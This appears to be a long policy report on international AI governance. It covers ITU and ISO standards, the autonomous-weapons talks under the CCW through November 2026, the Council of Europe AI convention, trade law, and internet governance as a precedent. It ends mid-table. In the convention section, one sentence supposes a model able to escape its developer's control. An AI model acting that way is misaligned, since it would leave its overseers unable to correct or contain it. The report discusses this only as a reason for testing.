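1. ITU's mandate does not give it authority over developers of general-purpose models. ISO/IEC 42001 applies to any organisation that develops or uses AI, including those developers, but only if they adopt it or a customer or law requires it.

2. The United States and China both belong to ITU and won seats on its council in November 2026. Their national standards organisations both take part in the joint AI committee of ISO and IEC.

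3. ITU can bind states on radio, but its AI standards are voluntary and it does not inspect developers. ISO and IEC cannot bind anyone. Private firms check compliance with ISO/IEC 42001, and governments can make standards binding through their own laws and contracts.

4. ITU held its first AI summit in 2017, published a standard on machine learning in mobile networks in 2019 and adopted its benchmark for foundation models in 2025. ISO and IEC created their AI committee in 2017 and published ISO/IEC 42001 six years later, after roughly three years of work on that standard.

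## Autonomous weapons in the conventional weapons treaty

Most governments want binding rules for autonomous weapons, which can identify, select and attack targets without a person intervening. Countries have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that includes all the leading military powers. In November 2026 they agreed to spend two more years writing rules, but did not decide whether the rules would be binding.

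### How the treaty works

Governments adopted the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) in 1980. Almost all its rules about particular weapons are in five protocols, and a state can join by accepting as few as two of them. The protocols cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. The parties can add a protocol on a new weapon without reopening the others, which made the CCW an obvious place to discuss autonomous weapons. Its 128 parties include the United States, China, Russia, India and Israel.

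By custom, the parties decide by consensus, so one objection can block a decision. Enforcement is also weak because the CCW has no inspectors and no body that rules on violations. Parties to the amended protocol on mines must report every year and punish individuals who break it, but a state that suspects another can do little more than ask for consultations.

Consensus has sometimes worked quickly. The parties began preparing a ban on blinding lasers in 1994 and adopted it in October 1995, before armies had deployed the weapons widely. The United States had been developing such lasers but dropped its opposition to the ban shortly before its adoption. Governments that want strong rules have also used the veto. In 2011 about fifty of them rejected an American-backed protocol on cluster munitions because it would have allowed some weapons that an existing treaty banned.

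### Twelve years of talks

The parties first met to discuss autonomous weapons in May 2014, and in 2016 they created a group of governmental experts on the subject. In 2019 they endorsed eleven guiding principles, including that humans remain responsible for the use of these weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) blames India, Israel, Russia and the United States for using the consensus rule to prevent anything more substantial.

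In 2023 the parties asked the experts to write elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", so the elements could end up in a treaty or in voluntary guidance. The experts had ten days of formal meetings a year for three years. The treaty's own annual meeting in 2025 lasted only 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*, and delegations skipped the general debate.

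The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Their chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented it at a preparatory meeting the following week. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* is an automatic transcript of that meeting. The report describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, which the group had never managed to do before. It also affirms that the law of war applies to these weapons, that their users need "control and human judgment", and that responsibility cannot pass to a machine.

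Several requirements were dropped in the last week. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. Brazil, Ireland and Norway regretted losing language on whether the weapons are reliable and predictable and whether their actions can be traced. Ireland also wanted lawyers to review a weapon again after its maker modifies it.

Suppose an army sends a drone over a ten-kilometre square to destroy any artillery it finds, and nobody approves the individual strikes. A rule on predictability would require the army to know beforehand how often the drone mistakes a tractor for a howitzer. A rule on traceability would require it to keep records that investigators could use to determine why the drone hit a farm. A rule on modifications would require a new legal review if a software update enabled the drone to attack trucks as well. The September report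 calls for users to be able to understand a weapon's anticipated effects, but includes none of these three more specific rules.

### What governments want

The largest group wants a binding protocol that bans some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest. Its leading members include Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. Norway and Switzerland also want binding rules but would combine them with guidelines. France also favours banning some weapons and regulating the rest, and would accept negotiations, although it said in September that it would work towards any mandate that everyone could support.

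Supporters of a treaty still have to agree on what to ban. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the Geneva Conventions, wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people. The ban on unpredictable weapons had broad support in the expert group. But Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) concedes that the group was not discussing the campaign's main demand, a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

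The United States prefers voluntary norms and national measures under existing law. It wants governments to work out in more detail how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons and to tell each other how they comply. India also wants governments to compare their national practices, and it warns against stigmatising the technology. Existing law already forbids indiscriminate attacks with any weapon, but it does not settle how well a commander must understand a machine before using it. Austria fears that every country will answer that question differently.

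Russia sees no convincing case for new restrictions. It argues that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians and that each state should decide how humans control them. A drone that reliably recognised an ambulance might be safer than an unguided shell, but testing would have to show that a particular drone can do this. The September report contains no firm requirement that these weapons be reliable.

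China's position is harder to classify. It supports developing rules within the CCW and called in September for a mandate acceptable to everyone. In a 2022 paper, it distinguished acceptable from unacceptable autonomous weapons. But it defined the unacceptable kind very narrowly, for example as weapons that nobody can switch off once launched, so a ban would affect few systems that any army is likely to buy.

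### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's parties hold a review conference about every five years. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons. Before the 2026 conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, Belgium joined the six leading states in proposing negotiations. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

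Russia delayed the first day by objecting to the agenda. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that the United States then proposed spending five years on optional guidelines. Israel also opposed binding rules. Delegates reached a compromise at about 4:30 a.m. on Saturday 21 November.

The parties gave the expert group a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate" an international instrument. They will decide whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework only after it is drafted. The Swiss president of the conference called this a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a treaty. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, described the result as a glass half full or half empty in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

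The new mandate goes somewhat further than the old one, because the experts must now write an instrument, not just its elements. The compromise also gave the United States much less time than it wanted. But the states that removed the requirements on reliability and traceability in September can object again in 2028, once they have seen exactly how the treaty would restrict them.

Even a successful protocol would cover only part of military AI. If software draws up a list of targets and an officer approves each one after a few seconds, the weapon that strikes them is not autonomous in the sense the experts have been discussing. Stop Killer Robots cites reports linking this broader category of military AI to serious harm to civilians in Gaza and Iran.

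### Other places to negotiate

Supporters of a treaty could try to get around the veto without leaving the CCW. Under Article 8 of the convention, a majority of the parties (currently 65) can have the UN secretary-general convene a conference, open to all states, on a new protocol. Stop Killer Robots says that 66 parties declared themselves ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft. That is only one more than needed, and some of those governments might not want to force a conference on the major powers. The convention also requires such a conference to adopt a protocol in the same manner as the original treaty, which governments adopted by consensus, so a single state might still be able to block the protocol there.

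The UN General Assembly decides by vote. Its First Committee, in which all UN members discuss disarmament, adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. In 2024 it voted 161 to 3, with 13 abstentions, for a resolution that set up talks in New York that included every state, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*. In 2025 the committee voted 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, the campaign reports in *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. A 2026 resolution won 163 votes, by Stop Killer Robots' count. None of these resolutions is binding, and support has barely changed in four years because it was almost universal at the start.

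A separate 2025 resolution covered military AI more broadly and provided for a three-day meeting of states in 2026. The United States had voted for a similar resolution a year earlier but voted against this one, along with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. The American delegation objected that the resolution could lead to a global governance regime, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

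The Netherlands and South Korea began a series of summits on responsible military AI in The Hague in 2023. These produce voluntary declarations. The United States and China both endorsed the first one. About sixty governments endorsed the second, in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present signed, and neither the United States nor China did. Both countries stopped endorsing the declarations even though no state had a veto at the summits and the texts were not binding, so their reluctance evidently has causes other than the CCW's procedure.

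### What the landmine ban achieved

The usual model for moving negotiations out of the CCW is the Ottawa Treaty on anti-personnel mines. In May 1996 the CCW's parties restricted mines further but did not ban them. That October, Canada invited governments to return to Ottawa and sign a ban by the end of the following year. Supporters wrote the treaty outside the CCW under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote, and 122 states signed it in December 1997.

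The United States, Russia, China and India have never joined the mine ban treaty, but it still had a considerable effect. Its parties destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines, legal exports almost stopped, and the United States largely gave up using the weapons. The ban has proved fragile where governments fear invasion. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all announced their withdrawal in 2025, citing the threat from Russia.

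The Arms Trade Treaty is another precedent, arguably a more encouraging one. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked it at a UN conference in March 2013. Supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it within a week by 154 votes to 3. China joined in 2020, but Russia has not joined and the United States never ratified it. However, the governments that blocked the treaty were fairly isolated, whereas opposition to binding rules on autonomous weapons comes from some of the countries that develop them.

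Autonomous weapons would also be harder to ban than mines. A mine is easy to recognise, and a government can count its stockpile. A drone that waits for an operator's approval may differ from one that attacks on its own by a single software setting, so photographs of the wreckage would seldom show whether its user had broken the rules. By the 1990s many generals thought they could manage without mines, whereas armies value autonomy more each year, partly because a drone that needs no radio link keeps working when the enemy jams radio signals.

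In September, Singapore said that a binding treaty would "hardly be considered effective" without the states most capable of developing autonomous weapons. That overstates the problem if the aim is to slow the spread of these weapons. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns on risks from AI, told NPR that criminal groups and other non-state actors can easily buy or build some of them. A treaty among a hundred countries could restrict exports and give companies a reason to refuse certain customers. Singapore's objection is much more convincing if the aim is to restrain the arms race between the United States, China and Russia, because a treaty without them would not require any of them to change its plans.

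Leaving the CCW would also do diplomatic harm. South Africa, which wants negotiations, warned in September that moving to other forums would deepen divisions. India and Russia, which benefit from the veto, also insist on keeping the subject in the CCW. Supporters of a treaty may therefore do best to spend the next two years finishing a detailed text that they could take elsewhere if the parties block it in 2028. By then, however, armies may have bought so many autonomous weapons that fewer governments want to give them up.

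### Whether a new AI body would face the same veto

A dedicated AI body that decided by consensus would have the same problem as the CCW, since the same governments would belong to it. Majority voting would produce a treaty, but a state that lost the vote could refuse to join it. The blinding laser ban suggests that a policy change by the United States, Russia or China would matter more than moving the talks to a new institution.

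A permanent body could still improve the technical work. The American delegation said in September that the experts had run out of time on questions such as when to review a modified weapon, and it suggested more sessions and specialised subgroups. Ten days a year is very little for such work. A standing staff could develop reliability tests between meetings, if armies were willing to share enough about their weapons to make the tests realistic.

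Many agreements on AI exclude military uses. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes, the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI excludes national defence, and the UN confined its new scientific panel to non-military AI. This lets governments cooperate on civilian AI without asking their defence ministries to accept inspection or reveal secrets. If one body handled both military and civilian AI, a dispute over drones could delay work on AI in hospitals.

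The exclusion is harder to maintain for a general-purpose model that both armies and civilians use. A civilian body that required developers to test such a model before release would indirectly cover many of its military users. A developer could avoid this requirement by training a separate model for the army, and the most dangerous systems might then be ones no outsider had tested.

### The four questions

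1. The CCW places duties on states and has no authority over the developer of a general-purpose model. A protocol could lead defence ministries to demand test results from their suppliers, but a developer that did not sell to armies would be unaffected.

2. The United States and China are both parties, as are Russia, India and Israel. This is the CCW's main advantage over a treaty negotiated elsewhere.

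3. A protocol binds the states that accept it, but there is none on autonomous weapons. The CCW has no inspectors to check compliance.

4. The parties took five years to endorse voluntary principles, from 2014 to 2019, and another seven to agree on elements of an instrument. If they adopt a binding protocol at the end of 2028, it will have taken more than fourteen years, not counting the time states need to ratify it.

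## Human rights and trade law applied to AI

Governments already have legal duties that apply to AI, even though nobody had AI in mind when they accepted them. Human rights law requires them to protect people, including from harm by companies, while trade law limits the burdens they may place on foreign products. These duties can conflict when a government regulates AI.

### The Council of Europe's convention

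The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. It began preparing a treaty on AI in 2019 and let eleven outside states join the negotiations, including the United States, Japan and Israel but not China. The result is the first binding international treaty on AI.

The Council of Europe's framework convention (2024) places duties on governments, which must in turn deal with companies. Governments must keep AI consistent with human rights and protect courts, elections and other democratic institutions from its misuse. They must have ways to assess and reduce risks, including testing systems before their first use "where appropriate". If software helps decide who receives welfare benefits, for example, the people affected must be able to get enough information to contest a decision, and to complain to an authority. The convention bans no uses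 of AI, but governments must consider whether to ban some.

An explanatory report from the Council of Europe (2024) adds that the convention creates no new human rights, and that governments can comply by keeping suitable laws they already have. The convention would therefore change little in countries with strong laws on discrimination and data protection.

The convention fully covers public authorities and the companies that work for them. For all other companies, each government can either apply the same principles or take "other appropriate measures", which may be voluntary. Norway has chosen to apply the principles, the EU will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine has chosen other measures. The organisation's Parliamentary Assembly, PACE, had always wanted the convention to cover private companies. Digital Watch reports that PACE considered the weak coverage a significant loophole,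 since companies develop many AI systems.

Governments need not apply the convention to AI that protects their national security, and the convention does not cover national defence. If a model has both security and civilian uses, the convention still covers the civilian ones. Another exemption, for research on systems not yet available for use, matters more for frontier AI because it could cover a model throughout its training. This exemption does not apply if testing could interfere with human rights. A government could argue that testing a model able to escape its developer's control carries that risk, but the convention does not require it to take this view.

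Each party must name an independent domestic body to oversee compliance. Each party must also report within two years to a Conference of the Parties, where member governments discuss problems and make recommendations. The conference has no inspectors, and governments settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means they choose.

The Council of Europe's AI convention is not yet in force. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a page in the Dutch government's Treaty Database, listed 21 signatories on 23 October 2026, including Britain, Canada, Japan and the United States. Only the EU had ratified, in May. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three from Council of Europe member states. The EU covers 27 countries but is not itself a member state, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. If the other four ratifications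 needed arrived in December 2026, the convention would take effect on 1 April 2027.

### Whether states must already regulate extinction risk

The convention does not specifically address human extinction. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that states already have a legal duty to regulate that risk. They note that many experts take it seriously but disagree about how likely it is. Under the precautionary principle, scientific uncertainty does not justify delay when the damage could be irreversible. They argue that this principle now applies beyond the environment and requires governments to act, though others think it only permits them to. They conclude that governments must regulate AI developers, because the right to life obliges governments to protect people from private companies too.

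The evidence of risk includes a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers said AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Such a war might not kill everyone, and believing a catastrophe could happen is different from estimating its probability. But precaution requires only a credible threat, so this step in the argument is fairly sound.

It is harder to show that the precautionary principle covers AI. Its best-known version, in the 1992 Rio Declaration, concerns environmental damage. Druzin and colleagues point to later treaties on chemicals and biotechnology, and to a WTO agreement that allows provisional food safety measures when the evidence is insufficient. They also cite authorities against their position, including a 1998 statement by the WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals in trade disputes, that the principle still awaited "authoritative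 formulation" outside environmental law. Their examples could also weaken their argument, because states wrote precaution into particular treaties on food and chemicals, which suggests that they may need to do the same for AI.

Druzin and colleagues argue that precaution is a duty, relying partly on a 2011 advisory opinion from the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. The chamber said that states sponsoring mining companies must act on "plausible indications of potential risks", even without sufficient scientific evidence. In both seabed mining and AI, a government oversees a private company doing something poorly understood. But the law of the sea expressly makes states responsible for the miners they sponsor, and no treaty does this for AI developers.

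The right to life might fill that gap. It appears in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the United States has ratified and China has signed but not ratified. The UN committee that monitors the covenant says governments must protect people from reasonably foreseeable threats to life, including those from companies. However, the committee has been cautious about large, gradual dangers. In 2022 it found that Australia had violated Torres Strait Islanders' rights to culture and to private and family life by failing to protect them adequately from climate change. It found no violation of their right to life, partly because there was still time to protect the islands. The science of climate change is far more settled than the science of AI extinction risk, so a similar complaint about AI would probably fail.

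Even a government that accepted the duty would not know how much it had to do. It might publish a risk assessment, require tests before release or stop the training of very large models. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has objected that precaution can forbid both regulation and inaction, because both carry risks. For example, slower AI development could delay a new medicine, and the right to life also protects the patients waiting for it. Druzin and colleagues reply that AI's benefits do not justify delay when the possible loss is so great. Their reply is convincing for mandatory testing, which costs relatively little, but much less convincing for halting development.

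The argument therefore best supports a modest duty to investigate the risk and share the findings. The same tribunal said in an earlier case that "prudence and caution" required states to exchange information about risks. Druzin and colleagues hope that states will also fear for their reputations. But they describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each competitor gains by continuing, no matter what the others do. A duty that nobody enforces would leave most of that incentive in place.

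### What trade law allows

Trade law gives governments a more practical way to challenge each other's AI rules. The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade covers requirements for products. A government must treat foreign products no worse than domestic ones, and may not restrict trade more than necessary for a legitimate aim, such as safety or national security. If a relevant international standard exists, the government must base its rule on it, unless the standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for that aim. If a rule has a legitimate aim and follows such a standard, a WTO panel must presume that it does not restrict trade unnecessarily, but the complaining country can try to prove otherwise.

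Trade law affects how far a government can go beyond ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard whose auditors do not retest the model. A government that wanted test results could reasonably argue that a standard without tests cannot show whether a model is safe. Its case would be much stronger if there were an international standard for testing frontier models. A dedicated AI body could help national regulators considerably by writing one, even without inspectors.

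The agreement covers goods, such as a robot or a medical scanner that contains AI. A chatbot used over the internet is more likely to count as a service, which falls under a separate WTO agreement. A country's duties under that agreement depend largely on which services it has agreed to open to foreign companies. Antigua used it to challenge American restrictions on online gambling. In 2005 the Appellate Body accepted that the United States could restrict gambling to protect public morals, but found it had not shown that it treated foreign and domestic betting on horse races alike. Antigua later won the right to retaliate by $21 million a year, but the United States still did not comply.

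WTO members can also invoke a security exception, which covers nuclear materials, military supplies, and action during war or another "emergency in international relations". In 2019 a WTO panel ruled that it could review whether such an emergency existed, and accepted that one did between Russia and Ukraine. The United States insists that each government decides for itself whether the exception applies. A general fear of dangerous AI fits the exception poorly, because the danger need not come from a war or conflict between states. An importing country in open conflict with the exporter would have a much better claim.

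WTO enforcement has weakened too. The United States has blocked appointments to the Appellate Body, which has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019. A government that loses before a panel can file an appeal that nobody will decide, unless it has agreed to use arbitration instead.

### Limits on demands for source code

Some trade agreements bar governments from making companies hand over source code, the instructions that programmers write, as a condition of selling their software. This is meant to prevent governments from passing a foreign company's secrets to its local competitors. The agreements differ considerably in their exceptions for regulators.

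| Agreement | What it protects | Room for regulators |
|---|---|---|
| Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), 2018 | Source code of mass-market software | Excludes critical infrastructure; governments may require changes to make software lawful |
| United States, Mexico and Canada, 2020 | Source code and the algorithms expressed in it | Regulators and courts may demand access for a specific investigation or inspection, with safeguards against disclosure |
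| EU and Britain, 2020 | Source code | General exceptions can cover certification; courts and competition authorities may order access |

These clauses restrict AI regulation less than it might seem. A laboratory can question a model to test whether it helps with weapons, without reading any code. It is less clear whether the clauses protect a model's weights, which are numbers set by training rather than instructions someone wrote. An inspector might need the weights to find out how easily someone could remove a model's safeguards, and might need the training code to check a company's account of how it built the model.

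In October 2023 the United States withdrew its support for a source-code rule in WTO talks on digital trade, to leave room for regulation at home. The text negotiators published in 2024 had no such rule, but the source-code clauses in existing agreements remained.

### When an inspection becomes a trade dispute

Suppose the Council of Europe's AI convention is in force and two countries have joined it. Both also belong to the WTO and to a trade agreement that, like the North American one, limits when governments can demand source code. The importing country requires a laboratory on its territory to inspect every general-purpose model before sale. The laboratory checks whether the model discriminates in hiring or helps with weapons, and it may read the training code. Each inspection takes three months. The exporting country objects on behalf of its leading developer.

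The importing country says it is meeting its duties under the convention to test systems and give information to authorised bodies. The exporting country answers that the convention requires tests only where appropriate, and that its own voluntary code is enough. It adds that laboratories abroad could do the same tests, and that the source-code clause allows only "specific" inspections, not the inspection of every model.

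A WTO panel could decide whether the inspection restricts trade too much, but it could not enforce the importing country's human rights duties. A panel under the trade agreement could rule on the source code. Governments settle disputes under the convention by whatever peaceful means they choose, and the International Court of Justice could hear the case only if both governments accepted its authority. None of these bodies can overrule the others. International law ranks a few rules above others. Duties under the UN Charter prevail over other treaties, and no treaty can permit torture or genocide. But these rules would not settle a dispute over inspecting a model.

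The importing country may also back down before a ruling, because a trade dispute can end in lawful retaliation, while a government that does less testing than the convention requires faces no comparable consequence.

Many international lawyers would reply that such conflicts are usually avoidable, because one treaty seldom forbids exactly what another requires. The importing country could accept results from qualified foreign laboratories and ask for training code only when a model fails its first tests. This would give it a much better case under both trade agreements while still protecting people's rights. Trade law also allows strict safety rules. In 2001 the Appellate Body upheld France's ban on asbestos against a Canadian complaint and confirmed that countries may choose their own level of health protection.

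When judges interpret a treaty, international law also requires them to take account of other rules that apply between the parties, including other treaties. In 2006, however, a WTO panel decided that it had to consider such rules only if they bound all WTO members. A panel that followed this reading would not have to consider the Council of Europe's convention, even if both countries in the dispute had joined it.

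The beef hormone dispute is a less comforting precedent than asbestos. From 1989 the European Community banned imports of beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. The UN's food standards body approved limits for several of these hormones in 1995 by 33 votes to 29, which strengthened the American case at the WTO. The Appellate Body ruled in 1998 that precaution did not excuse the European Community from basing its ban on a proper risk assessment. The Europeans kept the ban, and the United States put tariffs on about $117 million of European goods a year. The two sides settled in 2009, with a larger quota for hormone-free beef.

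The rules on food require more scientific proof than those on technical barriers, so an AI regulator would have a somewhat easier task than a food regulator. But the evidence for extinction risk from AI is closer to the evidence on the hormones than to that on asbestos, whose dangers were well established. Exceptions and interpretation work best when the evidence is strong, so a government acting on precaution might have to accept retaliation or bargain for years.

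### The four questions

1. The Council of Europe's convention can cover developers of general-purpose models, but each government decides whether to apply its principles to them or use other measures. Trade law places no duties on developers. It limits what governments may demand of them.

2. The United States has signed the convention without ratifying it, and China has not signed. China would need an invitation and the consent of every party to join. Both countries belong to the WTO.

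3. The convention will bind its parties once it is in force, but it relies on national oversight and reports. WTO rules already bind members, and panels can rule on complaints, although a losing government can often block the result by appealing. Neither system inspects AI models.

4. The Council of Europe took almost five years, from 2019 to 2024, to adopt its convention, which was still not in force in late October 2026. The WTO has no binding rule specifically on AI. Its general rules date from 1995 and apply without new negotiations.

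## Internet governance as a precedent

Engineers and companies wrote most of the internet's technical rules and governments largely accepted them afterwards, whereas governments themselves negotiated the human rights and trade rules that now apply to AI. Supporters of a distributed system for AI often cite the internet as evidence that a global technology does not need a central authority. But the bodies that run the internet have kept to a narrow set of tasks, and governments have argued for more than twenty years over who should handle the rest.

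### Who runs what

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes protocols, the shared rules computers use to communicate. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) coordinates domain names and the numerical addresses behind them, so that no name or address is assigned twice. The Internet Governance Forum is a UN meeting where governments, companies, engineers and campaigners discuss policy.

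The IETF has no formal membership. Anyone can join a mailing list, propose a draft and argue about it. Working groups decide by "rough consensus", which means the chair judges whether the group has properly considered every serious objection, even if some objectors remain unconvinced. Chairs don't count votes, but they sometimes ask a meeting to hum for or against a proposal to get a sense of opinion. Senior engineers then review the text, and use of the resulting standard is voluntary.

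In April 2014, a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) posted its first draft of TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol that encrypts web traffic. In 2016 an association of large banks asked the group to keep an older method that let them decrypt and inspect traffic inside their own networks. That method also let anyone who later obtained a server's key read traffic recorded years before. The group refused, and the IETF published the standard in August 2018. The IETF's practice of deciding by rough consensus had let engineers turn down a rich industry, but it did not stop supporters of inspection from taking a variant to ETSI, a European standards organisation, which published it that autumn.

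ICANN, a Californian non-profit founded in 1998, decides which top-level domains, such as .com, exist. It enforces its rules through contracts with the companies that run them, and governments only advise it. In 2012 the retailer Amazon applied to run .amazon, and Brazil and Peru objected that the name belonged to their region. ICANN's governmental committee advised against the application in 2013, after the United States dropped its opposition to that advice, and the board rejected it in 2014. Amazon appealed to an independent panel, which found in 2017 that the board had deferred to governments without itself identifying a good public-interest reason. Talks between Amazon and the governments failed, and the board let the application proceed in 2019. Verisign, the American company that maintains the master list of top-level domains, added .amazon in 2020. A company could hardly have prevailed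 over several governments in a UN agency.

The Internet Governance Forum has met every year since 2006. By its own description, it adopts no resolutions or treaties. The UN secretary-general appoints 40 advisers from governments, business, civil society and the technical community to help plan its programme. Cihon and colleagues point out that the forum has no mandate even to consolidate principles.

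### The Dubai conference of 2012

Many governments disliked this system because they thought it gave the United States too much control. *Internet Governance and International Law* (Fidler, 2013) traces the dispute to 2003, when China, supported by developing countries, proposed an international internet organisation and a treaty. A UN summit in Tunis in 2005 created the Forum instead. Governments clashed again in December 2012, at an ITU conference in Dubai held to revise a 1988 telecommunications treaty.

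ITU's secretary-general had said the Dubai conference would not deal with internet governance, but Russia proposed giving states "equal rights to manage the Internet", including its names and addresses. In the early hours of 13 December, the chair asked delegates to raise their name plates to give a "sense of the room", then declared that they had adopted a resolution on the internet. Ermert (2012), in *WCIT Split After Split “Vote” On Internet Governance Resolution*, reports that New Zealand, Sweden and Spain objected because ITU normally decides by consensus and had promised to do so in Dubai.

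Later that day, governments voted to recognise a right of states to access international telecommunication services. ITU's *Conference concludes in Dubai* records the objection that human rights belong to individuals, not states. The United States then announced that it would not sign the treaty. In *US Ambassador Kramer's Remarks on the WCIT*, Kramer (2012) gave five reasons, including a new article on unsolicited bulk messages. Kramer argued that spam is a form of content, so a rule against it could lead to rules against political speech.

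Of the 144 delegations entitled to vote, 89 signed, including China, Russia, Brazil and many African countries. The 55 that did not sign included the United States, Japan and the EU member states, but also Kenya, Costa Rica and Colombia, so the split was not simply between rich and poor countries.

The text was milder than the dispute over it suggests. The treaty in ITU's *Final Acts of the World Conference on International Telecommunications* (2013) only asks states to "endeavour" to keep networks secure and to limit bulk messages. The internet resolution was not binding. Its most disputed line, that all governments should have an equal role in internet governance, came from the Tunis summit, where the United States had accepted it. The United States therefore objected less to the principle than to applying it through ITU. According to Fidler, opponents feared that governments would use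 the resolution to press for more control.

*WCIT*, by the European digital rights group EDRi, predicted that the new treaty would have little practical effect. States that rejected it remained bound by the old one, so the attempt to update a common set of rules produced two sets. A majority could adopt the treaty but could not give the ITU authority over networks in countries that refused it.

### The end of American stewardship in 2016

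The critics were right that the US government had a special role. ICANN managed internet names and addresses under a contract with the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department. Before Verisign made any change ICANN requested to the master list of top-level domains, NTIA checked that ICANN had followed the correct procedure. This role was mostly clerical, but it became harder to defend after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in 2013.

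In March 2014, NTIA announced that it intended to hand its role to the "global multistakeholder community" and asked ICANN to organise a plan (NTIA, 2014). NTIA ruled out any plan that would give the role to a government or an intergovernmental organisation. ICANN was to work with the IETF and other affected technical bodies (CircleID, 2014). Their plan, which took two years, gave the groups that make up ICANN, including its governmental committee, the power to remove directors and reject budgets.

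NTIA's *Update on the IANA Transition* (2016) says the agency accepted the transition plan in June 2016. Senator Ted Cruz tried to stop the transfer, according to Data Center Knowledge's *18 Years in the Making* (2016). Critics warned that authoritarian governments could take control of the internet, but this has not happened. Four American states sued, but a federal judge in Texas refused to intervene, and the contract expired on 1 October. ICANN now deals with Verisign directly, under a contract that NTIA describes in its final report.

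The United States gave up control voluntarily, which is encouraging for anyone who wants governments to share authority over AI, but it gave up very little. ICANN remained in California under American law, and most of the largest internet companies remained American. Letting outsiders decide whether a leading American AI company could release a model would be a far greater concession.

### The UN review of December 2025

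The Forum's mandate was temporary, and in 2025 the UN General Assembly had to decide whether to renew it. Members of the G77, a large group of developing countries, complained that governments and companies in rich countries were increasingly making decisions that affected them. According to Global Partners Digital's *WSIS+20* (2025), negotiators also considered giving governments a separate segment of the Forum, which raised fears that other participants would lose influence. Ermert's *Internet Governance* reports that the United States wanted the UN to stay out of the subject, while Russia wanted to give the UN and ITU more authority.

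Late drafts failed, and the Assembly's president had to step in, according to Afnic, which runs France's .fr domain. Governments adopted the final text on 17 December without a vote, though the United States, the G77 and others distanced themselves from parts of it. The UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025) makes the Internet Governance Forum permanent and calls for a dialogue among governments "with the participation of all stakeholders". In *WSIS+20 Reaffirms Multistakeholder Governance and a Lasting IGF*, written for the Internet Society, Rosas (2025) called the decision a significant victory.

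The Forum became permanent without gaining any power to make decisions. Its lack of power probably helped, because countries that wanted opposite things from the UN could all accept a discussion. Funding is still a problem. UN DESA's *Internet Governance Forum Expert Group Meeting* (2026) expects the UN's regular budget to cover only part of the Forum's costs, with most staff and activities still depending on voluntary contributions. The experts at that meeting wanted the Forum to produce more useful policy advice but not to negotiate it. The Forum's next meeting opens in Nairobi on 14 December 2026 (APC, 2026), and the General Assembly will review the wider arrangements in 2035 (IISD).

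### The case for copying the model

Kerry and colleagues use the internet as a model for their "network of networks". They argue it shows that companies, engineers and civil society can organise themselves internationally and deal with complicated technology for decades. Kerry worked on the 2016 transition, initially in government and then for the law firm advising on ICANN's new structure. This experience gives the account authority, but Kerry also has a stake in the transition's reputation.

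The IETF's approach is also attractive for AI because its engineers test protocols while writing them. When browser makers tested TLS 1.3, they found that some older network equipment blocked it. The engineers changed the protocol so that its traffic looked like the previous version's, and the connections worked. Diplomats negotiating a treaty would have been unlikely to find that problem.

Kerry and colleagues also compare spare institutions to the internet's spare cables. But moving a proposal to a different forum may change the resulting rule, whereas sending a message through a different cable doesn't change the message. They also cite Metcalfe's law, by which the effect of a network grows with the square of the number of points it connects. Ten institutions can have 45 pairwise links, and a hundred can have 4,950. Those links can spread information quickly, but each one takes up somebody's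 time.

They acknowledge that AI raises much broader policy questions than connecting computers does, and therefore needs more involvement from governments.

### Coordination and restraint

The most serious difficulty with the precedent is that internet bodies coordinate people who all want to connect, whereas AI safety sometimes requires restraining people who would gain by breaking the rules. Invented scores can illustrate the difference. Higher scores are better, and the first number in each pair belongs to the first network or developer.

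| Who follows the rule | Two networks deciding whether to use a shared protocol | Two AI developers deciding whether to test before release |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 |
| Only the first | 0 and 0 | 0 and 5 |
| Neither | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |

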